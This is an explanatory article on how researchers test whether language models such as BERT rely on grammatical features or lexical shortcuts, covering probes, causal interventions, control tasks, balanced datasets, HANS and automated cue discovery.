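# Testing whether a language model uses a linguistic feature or a lexical shortcut

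## What it means for a prediction to depend on a feature

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. Given the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where [MASK] marks the missing verb, a good model gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock", because an English verb agrees in number with its subject, here "boy". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence to illustrate a recurring problem in the study of language models, which is that a correct prediction does not show how the model made it.

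A model that predicts "locks" in "the boy [MASK] the door" may have registered that the subject is singular. Or it may have seen "boy" and "locks" together so often in training that the pairing alone determines its prediction. Such a link between particular words and an answer is a lexical shortcut. The shortcut and the grammatical rule agree on this sentence, so it can't show which one the model used, and neither can a million other sentences on which they agree. Changing "boy" to "boys" does not help much, since "boys" and "lock" are just as familiar a pair. A sentence like "the parents of the boy [MASK] the door" is a better test because grammar requires "lock", while the familiar pairing of "boy" and "locks" favours "locks".

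A feature is a characteristic of a text that takes one of several values. For example, the number of the subject is either singular or plural. A prediction depends on a feature if changing only that feature would change the prediction. Most of the difficulty in testing this is keeping everything else the same.

### The parts of the model and the tools

Models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). In the sentence about the boy, "boy" and "keys" can each be a single token, and the [MASK] marker is also a single token.

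The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Because the layers combine vectors, information about "boy" can reach the position of the missing verb. After a few layers, the hidden state at [MASK] may encode that the subject is singular, although [MASK] itself has no grammatical number. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at [MASK] into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

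BERT, the model Canby and colleagues study, predicts masked words. It receives the words on both sides of the gap, so it can use "the door". GPT-type models predict the next word. They receive only "the boy with the keys" and assign a probability to each word that could come next. In both cases, training compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. This procedure does not favour a grammatical rule over a shortcut that predicts equally well.

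A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature's value from hidden states. To build one for this example, a researcher collects many sentences with a missing verb, labels each one singular or plural by its subject, and trains the probe to predict the label from the hidden state at [MASK]. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. More elaborate probes can detect more complicated patterns.

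An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to a hidden state, made to see whether the prediction changes. Replacing "boy" with "boys" is an intervention on the input. To intervene on a hidden state, the researcher alters the vector at [MASK] in some layer so that it encodes "plural", then runs the remaining layers with the altered vector. This is usually written do(Z = plural), where Z is the subject's grammatical number. If the preferred verb changes from "locks" to "lock", and the edit disturbed nothing else, the model was using the grammatical number it had encoded.

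### Readable, used, and used as the task requires

Suppose a probe outputs "singular" for the boy sentence and is right on nearly every other sentence too. This is not enough to conclude that the model predicted "locks" because the subject is singular. That conclusion requires three claims: that the subject's number can be read from the hidden state, that the model uses it, and that the model uses it in the way the task requires.

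A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading a feature the model already represents. Davies and Khakzar (2024) give an extreme example in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. An image-captioning system can consist of a fixed image network with a language model on top. One could describe the language model as a very powerful probe of the image network, but nobody would say the image network can write captions. One common safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise.

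Models do not always use the features that probes can read from them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read nesting depth, distance, and the "top of the stack", the most recent bracket still open. Deleting the directions that encode depth and distance barely affected performance on the task, but cutting the connection through which the models looked up the top of the stack made performance collapse.

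In larger models, the information a probe can read overlaps only partly with the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranks the components of the hidden state by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their components. Deleting the shared components flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap between what can be read and what is used also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models scored fairly well on both reading and use, while in Qwen3 14B a relation could often be read from directions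 that had little effect on the model's word predictions.

To use number as the task requires, a model must respond to the number of the subject and ignore the number of any other noun. No single intervention can show both. Suppose setting the subject's number to plural changes BERT's prediction from "locks" to "lock", but changing the number of "keys" does the same. BERT then uses the subject's number, but it also uses the number of a noun it should ignore.

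### Do readable features go with correct behaviour?

If readable syntax explained grammatical behaviour, models with more readable syntax should do better on tests of grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on ("boy" to "locks", for instance), and scored each probe by the share of correct links it recovered. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ minimally and only one is acceptable. A model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. They then used regressions, with one data point per model, to test whether probe scores predicted BLiMP accuracy.

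They mostly did not:

| Test | Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | Structural (distances in the tree) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| All of BLiMP | Head word (which word each word depends on) | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |

Anaphor agreement, the match between a word like "himself" and the noun it refers to, was the only one of 13 phenomena with a significant relation after correction for multiple tests. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result. They had also trained a control probe on a task with no syntax in it, recovering how similar two words are in a fixed table of word vectors. That probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, though there was no reason to expect it to, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

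A closer look at four difficult test sets gave the same result. For each sentence, the team checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb, and whether the model had got the pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed about 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

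This is good evidence against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model. A regression across 32 models tests whether differences in probe scores predict differences in grammatical performance, and they could fail to do so even if every model relied on syntax. The task also requires far less than a full dependency tree, since choosing "locks" takes little more than the number of the subject. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they made no interventions. They conclude that behavioural tests remain the gold standard, but a high score on BLiMP, like a correct "locks", may or may not come from the feature the test was meant to isolate.

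### Readable early, effective late or never

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did intervene, and followed models through training. The experiment covers six sizes of Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with public snapshots from different stages of training. Xun used eight snapshots of each size, between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, and ran four families of tasks on every snapshot. The tasks are controlled contrasts between answers, and some include distracting cues or a default answer that the model has to override.

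Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target variable from the hidden state, how well the model's output separated right from wrong answers, and whether pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction changed the output. The first two measurements use AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For the third, Xun computed e, the average change in the answer score, which is the correct token's raw score minus that of its highest-scoring alternative. The same push along random directions gave a baseline with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reported effect is z = (e − μ)/σ.

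The probe was nearly perfect from the start, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 on. The output improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. The push had almost no effect, with z between −2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot. Four of the other five results were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four came within the first 2,000 steps. The one positive result (z = 2.49, in the largest model at step 8,000) had disappeared by the next snapshot. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside this range, so the positive result means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for four negatives among the twelve earliest combinations.

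Stronger interventions did not help within the range Xun tried, so the null result is probably not due to too weak an intervention. However, the largest effect anywhere was 0.016, below the measurement noise for the two biggest models (0.029 and 0.033), so small real effects in those models would have been missed. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, supported the same conclusion less strongly, and it counts only as weak under the rules Xun had set in advance. The variable could be read almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, which may also mean that it was nearly explicit in the prompt. Most importantly, adding a probe's direction to a hidden state is not the same as resetting the feature. The null result shows that the best direction for reading the variable was poor for controlling the models' behavior, but the models may have used the same information in some other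 form.

There is better evidence that BERT uses the grammatical number of the subject. Millière describes experiments by Lasri and colleagues (2022) in which BERT's accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell after they erased number from its hidden states.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence from performance. Competence, as Noam Chomsky used the word in 1965, is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, while performance is actual speech, with its distractions, memory limits and slips of the tongue. A tired speaker who says "the boy with the keys lock the door" still knows the rule for subject-verb agreement.

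Fluent speakers choose between "crosses" and "cross" by the number of the subject, whether or not a phrase interrupts the sentence. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) adapt this idea to models in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They consider a model competent at a task to the extent that its predictions depend on the features that determine the answer and on no others. Accuracy cannot measure this, because any test set is finite and shortcuts may still work on its sentences. A model that relies on the pairing of "boy" with "locks" scores well until someone tests it on sentences that break the pairing. Davies and colleagues found that BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had almost identical average accuracy on 14 tasks about word relations but different scores on a competence measure based on interventions.

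Larger models can also be accurate without behaving consistently, and this can be detected without examining their internals. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) poses each ordering problem in two versions that should get equally correct answers. On chains of 1,024 front/behind relations, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 77.5% of the time on the original version, but for 32.7% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two versions right. Consistency alone would also mislead, because weak models sometimes give the same wrong answer twice.

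Whether the distinction applies to models is debatable. Models do not get tired, and Millière doubts that a badly designed test is equivalent to a human slip. He suggests a closer parallel is when several internal mechanisms compete to control the output, so that a model can have the capacity to compute something but its output may not reflect it.

### When the format is at fault

A model's competence can also exceed its test scores because of how it is tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt format, tokenization, context length and output constraints among the things that can make a capable model fail. Millière recounts an example from grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical, and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities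 that models gave to minimal pairs built from the same sentences, and found performance at or near ceiling on most of the phenomena. Answering the direct question requires knowing what "grammatical" means as well as knowing grammar.

Answer format can greatly distort a model's score. In *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a Mistral model scored 0.170 on English questions when its answer had to match the expected string exactly, and 0.627 when a judge assessed only the content. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) withdraws one of its own main findings for this reason. A deficit of 3.0 percentage points in commonsense reasoning became an advantage of 1.7 points when the same 300 questions asked for a single letter. The single-letter format also distorted scores. On logic questions, it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

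A model may encode information but fail to express it in its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions about which of two events causes the other, and compares a probe's output with the model's reply in the same run. It argues that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it. But models often don't use information that a probe can read, so a successful probe alone is not enough reason to discount a wrong reply.

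The format objection is useful only if it can be tested. If the format caused a low score, the score should recover when the format changes and the feature stays the same, as it did with the minimal pairs. The missing-verb test is fairly well protected from this objection because it only compares two probabilities and does not require the model to make a judgement or reply in a particular style. But its format still limits which sentences it can use. Canby and colleagues kept only sentences for which both forms of the verb were in BERT's vocabulary, because BERT fills each gap with one token and so cannot produce a verb that takes two.

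## Stating what should matter and building the data

Before choosing any sentences, a researcher has to write down what the correct answer depends on. Davies and colleagues describe a task as two steps that generate its data:

x ~ P(x | Z_c, Z_e)

y ~ P(y | Z_c)

Here x is the text with its gap, y is the correct answer, and "~" means "drawn from". Z_c stands for the causal properties, which determine the answer, and Z_e for the environmental properties, which vary in the text without determining the answer. Both affect the text, but only Z_c appears in the second step.

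In real text, Z_e can still predict y. Davies and colleagues allow for a hidden confounder, S, that links the two. For example, an article about political parties contains many plural nouns, so a sentence from it is more likely than average to have a plural subject and to have another plural noun just before the verb. The second noun then predicts the form of the verb without affecting it, and a model can learn to rely on that noun.

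### Drawing the graph

A competence graph shows the same information in a diagram. It has a node for each property and one for the answer, with arrows for direct effects. A property is causal if a path of arrows leads from it to the answer.

In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", an arrow runs from the grammatical number of the subject to the verb. The number of "keys" is environmental because it determines whether the sentence contains "key" or "keys" but has no arrow to the verb. Whether a phrase interrupts the sentence is also environmental. In an example from Davies and colleagues, "orangutans are primates" and "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates" both need "are".

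Their second task is hypernym prediction, which means naming a broader category that something belongs to. In "orangutans are ___", both "primates" and "apes" are correct. The causal property is the relation between the two words, such as an orangutan being a kind of primate. The subject's grammatical number is now environmental, because "an orangutan is a ___" has the same answers. This assumes that "primate" and "primates" count as one answer. If they counted as two, number would be causal again, so the graph depends on how the researcher defines an answer.

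Davies and colleagues call a dependency spurious if changing an environmental property changes the model's prediction. A model that answers "primates" for "orangutans" but "animal" for "an orangutan" has a spurious dependency, even though both answers are true.

### A thousand sentences

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences to test subject-verb agreement, each with another noun between the subject and the verb. In 900 of them, the two nouns are both singular or both plural. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets those 900 right and scores 90%.

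| Subject | Nearest noun | Sentences collected | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 600 | 40 |
| Plural | Plural | 300 | 40 |
| Singular | Plural | 60 | 40 |
| Plural | Singular | 40 | 40 |

The rarest combination has 40 sentences, so the researcher keeps a random 40 from each combination and discards the other 840. This crosses the feature with the cue, so each value of one occurs equally often with each value of the other. The nearest-noun rule now gets 80 of 160 sentences right, or 50%. Always choosing the singular verb also scores 50%, down from 66%. A rule that uses the subject's number still scores 100%.

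Natural text has the same problem. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. A version that received only the nouns was right about 95% of the time. The difference showed up on attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that have the opposite number from the subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network made errors in about 6% of cases and the nouns-only versions in 40% to 46%. The nearest-noun rule gets all of these cases wrong. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) follows the same logic and tracks agreement accuracy separately for each type of sentence, because the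 overall average can hide surface-level heuristics.

Researchers still use the Wikipedia sentences. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses them to test interventions on Llama 3 8B. Canby and colleagues used them for BERT. In about 50,000 of their test sentences, a noun from a prepositional phrase came directly before the gap, and in about 35,000 of these it matched the subject in number. They subsampled the training data for the probes that they used to check their interventions, so that the noun's number was independent of the subject's, and kept the overall proportions of singular and plural the same.

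Making the subject's number independent of the nearest noun's number is a weaker condition than balancing the two. In those 50,000 sentences, about 72% of subjects and 82% of nearest nouns are singular. If the two were independent, they would still match in about 64% of sentences (0.72 × 0.82 + 0.28 × 0.18) because both are usually singular. A probe would gain nothing from the nearest noun, but the nearest-noun rule would still score 64%, so a model has to beat that score.

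Balancing also removes only the cues the researcher has thought of. If the subject is the first noun in all 160 sentences, the rule "agree with the first noun" scores 100%. Linzen and colleagues addressed this by constructing 80 sentences from two patterns. After "the toy(s) of the boy(s)", the next verb agrees with "toy(s)", while after "the toy(s) that the boy(s)", it agrees with "boy(s)". They used ten sets of nouns, with every combination of singular and plural in each pattern. On this set, the first-noun and nearest-noun rules each score only 75%.

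### Minimal pairs and unfamiliar words

Minimal pairs control for other differences within each pair. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) builds them from a template with an adjective, a subject, up to three phrases containing attractors, and a verb, with 700 pairs for each number of attractors. Only the verb form differs within a pair, so topic, length and the rarity of the subject can't by themselves make one sentence better than the other.

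A model could still choose the verb using an association between "boy" and "locks". The same study therefore replaces the subject with the invented words "[wug]" and "[wugs]", which the model has not seen with any verb. The model then needs a cue, such as an ending or earlier examples, to tell whether an invented word is singular or plural. If it missed that cue, it would fail for reasons unrelated to agreement.

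Another option is to combine real words into nonsense. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) filled nine sentence patterns with random words of the right grammatical category, producing sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects". Each pattern had 10,000 sentences, balanced between singular and plural. BERT did well on most patterns without an attractor. With an attractor, its accuracy fell close to chance, although it had handled sensible sentences with the same structure. The strangeness of the sentences doesn't explain the drop, since those without attractors were just as strange.

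Lasri and colleagues also replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. The words closest to the verb tended to matter most, even when they were in a different clause and should not have mattered. This is good evidence that BERT's success on ordinary sentences depends partly on familiar word sequences.

Nonsense sentences can introduce their own problems. BERT also failed on sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", but its performance recovered when the researchers added "that" after the first verb. Without "that", the second noun could be read as the object of "insist", so ambiguity was partly responsible for the failure. The attractors in this dataset always have the opposite number from the subject. That is fine for testing BERT as it is, but a probe trained on these sentences could learn to choose the opposite number from the nearest noun.

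### Splitting by word

If researchers split the data for a probe or classifier into training and test sets by sentence, most words in the test set will also appear in the training set, so the classifier can score well by memorizing words.

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found a lexical shortcut in classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". On BLESS, the largest of the paper's five datasets, a classifier that received only the identity of the second word reached an F1 score of 0.960 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding information about the contexts in which the words occur did not improve the score. The classifier could learn that pairs ending in "animal" are usually correct.

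Levy and colleagues then divided the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and test data. They had to discard about half of each dataset, because many pairs had one training word and one test word. The best score on BLESS fell to 0.665, but a classifier given only the second word still reached 0.637. The classifiers had learned which words tend to be categories, and mostly ignored whether the first word belonged to the category. When the researchers created false pairs such as "banana" and "animal", the classifiers accepted them almost as often as true pairs.

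A word split can fail because similar words end up in both the training and test data. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) gives the example of "device" in the training data and "appliance" in the test data. A classifier can learn that words near "device" in the vector space tend to be categories, and apply this to "appliance" without having seen it. Researchers also need a separate vocabulary for the validation data, which they use to choose a classifier's settings. Otherwise, as *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) points out, they will choose the settings under which the classifier memorises best.

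Splitting the words into separate groups can discard less than half of the data. *RankAlign* (2025), which trains language models on hypernyms, treats the words as a network with a link for each hypernym pair and uses an algorithm to divide the network into two separate parts. This leaves 2,676 training and 419 test examples, compared with 3,000 and 1,000 in a random split.

Exceptions are useful when a feature and a cue almost always agree. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains a probe on words whose first letter matches their first sound and tests it on exceptions like "hour", which takes "an" despite its spelling.

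### Control tasks

A word split makes memorising less useful, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, a version of the random-label check described earlier. The original task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "boy" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

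They tested several probes on hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is far better at memorising. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy at memorising. Canby and colleagues use the same term for how far an intervention leaves other features unchanged.

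The control task also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but the gap between its accuracy on the linguistic task and on the control task was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher because it makes individual words easier to identify.

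The same risk exists for subject number, because "boy" is always singular. A control task could assign a random label to each subject noun, so "boy" and "keys" might share a label. If a probe learned these labels from the hidden state at [MASK], that state must still carry information about which noun was the subject.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it learned little on its own. The paper questions whether random labels prevent the representation from helping. The concern is reasonable because a hidden state that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words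 easier to learn. A high control score is still a useful warning, but the probe may not be the only cause.

### Why a good feature does not guarantee a clean probe

A probe can pass a control task and still detect the wrong feature. If the subject and the nearest noun usually have the same number, a probe for one's number may partly detect the other's. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the target feature alone gives perfect accuracy.

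Their proof concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the probe's decision boundary and the closest training example. Common training methods approach this solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes. As a small example, suppose a hidden state has two entries: a encodes the number of the subject and b the number of the nearest noun, with positive values for plural. The training set has four sentences:

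| a | b | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Plural |
| −1 | −1 | Singular |
| 3 | −1 | Plural |
| −3 | 1 | Singular |

A probe that uses only *a* and one that uses *a* + *b* both classify all four correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Maximising the margin therefore produces the second probe, which gives both nouns equal weight. For a new sentence with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, this probe outputs "singular" although the subject is plural.

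The nouns match in half of these sentences, so the data are balanced. The probe still goes wrong because the two matching sentences are the two closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the unwanted feature to separate the classes only among these closest examples. Balancing the counts helps, but it can't rule out that separation.

The proof assumes that separate entries of the hidden state encode the two features, which is unlikely in a real model. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that did not rely on this assumption, using one synthetic and three real datasets. They first trained classifiers only on examples where an unwanted feature had a single value, so the classifiers did not use that feature. Then they used probes to find the feature in the hidden states and delete it. This should not have affected the classifiers, but their accuracy fell.

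The classifier's accuracy fell faster when the feature and the task label were more closely related. Kumar and colleagues measure this relationship with κ, the share of examples in which the two labels match (0.9 for the 1,000 sentences above). In one dataset, the task was to detect contradictions and the unwanted feature was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Repeated deletion reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of κ except 0.5, where the two labels were unrelated. On the synthetic data, it eventually did so at every level.

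A drop in accuracy after deleting a feature therefore does not by itself show that the model used the feature. This also weakens the evidence from the earlier experiment in which BERT became worse at agreement after researchers erased grammatical number, since the erasure may have removed other useful information.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to detect the problem:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

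For a probe of subject number, A is its accuracy on sentences where the two nouns differ in number, and A* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same sentences. A researcher can approximate a clean probe by training only on sentences whose nearest noun is singular. If the ordinary probe is 60% accurate and the clean one 95%, ψ is about 0.37. A ψ near 0 means the probe does about as well as the clean one where the cue is misleading.

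### When the graph is debatable

Some tasks have more than one valid graph. American English usually has "the team is", while British English also allows "the team are" when the speaker is thinking of the members. A graph for British usage therefore needs a causal property besides the noun's grammatical number. Davies and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each valid graph and taking the highest result, because a model that follows any of them is doing the task competently. This is sensible if the researcher lists the graphs in advance, since a graph added after seeing the results could be chosen to fit almost any behaviour.

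Two features may also be impossible to separate in grammatical sentences. "These boys" marks the plural twice, and "these boy" is ungrammatical, so no set of grammatical sentences can vary the number of the determiner independently of the number of the noun. A model that relies on "these" is using legitimate evidence about the subject. Using "the" in every sentence avoids the problem because "the" has the same form in the singular and the plural.

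Relations between word meanings are harder to separate. Davies and colleagues treat the relations in CALM's 14 word-meaning tasks as independent, but acknowledge that they are not. For example, knowing that a tree is made of bark is evidence that it is a plant. They argue that the irrelevant relations together may still be a fair stand-in for spurious word associations. This argument is more convincing for an average over many relations than for any single pair, where the "irrelevant" relation may be good evidence for the relevant one.

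The definition of a shortcut also has to change with the task. In agreement, the subject noun should affect the verb only through its number. Replacing "boy" with "girl" should leave the preferred verb form unchanged, and a model that changes it is relying on particular words. In hypernym prediction, replacing "orangutan" with "laser" should change the answer, because the task requires facts about the specific word. An invented word without any context has no correct answer. A shortcut here is better defined as choosing "animal" because it is a common category, whatever the first word is. False pairs like "banana" and "animal" test whether a model does this.

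Not all linguists would expect even agreement to follow a rule that is fully independent of the words involved. Lasri and colleagues note that some theories describe grammar as a collection of constructions, some abstract and others tied to particular words. On this view, BERT's trouble with nonsense sentences does not show that it failed to learn English grammar. But a model that prefers "the parents of the boy locks the door" is wrong on either view.

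## Editing the words of the input

The simplest intervention is to rewrite the text. A researcher who suspects a cue removes or replaces it, keeps the correct answer the same, and measures the change in the model's probability for the answer the cue favours:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

Here y is the answer the cue favours. In "the parents of the boy [MASK] the door", the suspected cue is "boy", which favours "locks". Replacing "boy" with "boys" removes the cue without changing the correct answer, "lock". If the probability of "locks" falls from 0.40 to 0.10, Δp is −0.30, and the prediction depended on a noun the model should have ignored. Averaging Δp over many sentences shows whether the dependence is systematic.

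### HANS and word overlap

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with about 393,000 training pairs, labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on such data answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They described three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one above it:

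| The hypothesis consists of | A pair on which the shortcut fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

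Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut, because far more examples support it than contradict it. About half of the 261 contradicting pairs have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. After training on MNLI, BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was almost always right when the answer was entailment and far below chance when it was not. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Random guessing would score near 50%, so 0% is evidence that BERT was following a consistent rule.

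The sentences are harder than MNLI's for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct, so the overlap shortcut does not explain their mistakes.

BERT was able to learn the distinction, and did very well on HANS when the team added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. However, it did not always generalise to types of sentence that the team had withheld. When none of the passive sentences in its training implied the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passives that did. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "no" to every passive, which would be a new shortcut.

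### Finding and removing cues automatically

HANS tests a shortcut that its designers already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues and then uses edits to test whether a model relies on them. The paper applies this method to BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI.

The search begins when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reads 5,000 MNLI examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "didn't". The same line can later check whether an edit has removed the cue.

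GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty rules were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava then used a significance test, corrected for the number of comparisons, to check whether each cue was associated with a label. A cue also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high with the cue as without it. Cues that passed had to pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten cues with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

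The cues predict labels in the data, but the model may not use them. The next step is to test the model on examples where the cue and the label conflict. For the negation cue, these are pairs in which the hypothesis contains a word like "never" but does not contradict the premise. The cue passes this test if the model answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed for both models. This is still only a correlation, because sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in other ways.

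GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the cue while preserving the relationship between the sentences. In one example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". This still contradicts the premise that both kinds of temple may take that form. The rule checks that the cue is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, judges the relationship without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

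Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava compute Δp for each pair of original and edited examples. A cue counts as confirmed if the average is below −0.03, or 3 percentage points, and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. The results were the same across three training runs of each model:

| Cue | Favoured label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift on BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
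| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
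| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
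| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Nine of the ten cues were confirmed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, but the nine are not separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap and six involve negation or absolute words. The edits also remove several cues at once when they occur together (four in the temple example), so the shift measured for each cue is an upper limit on what it contributes by itself.

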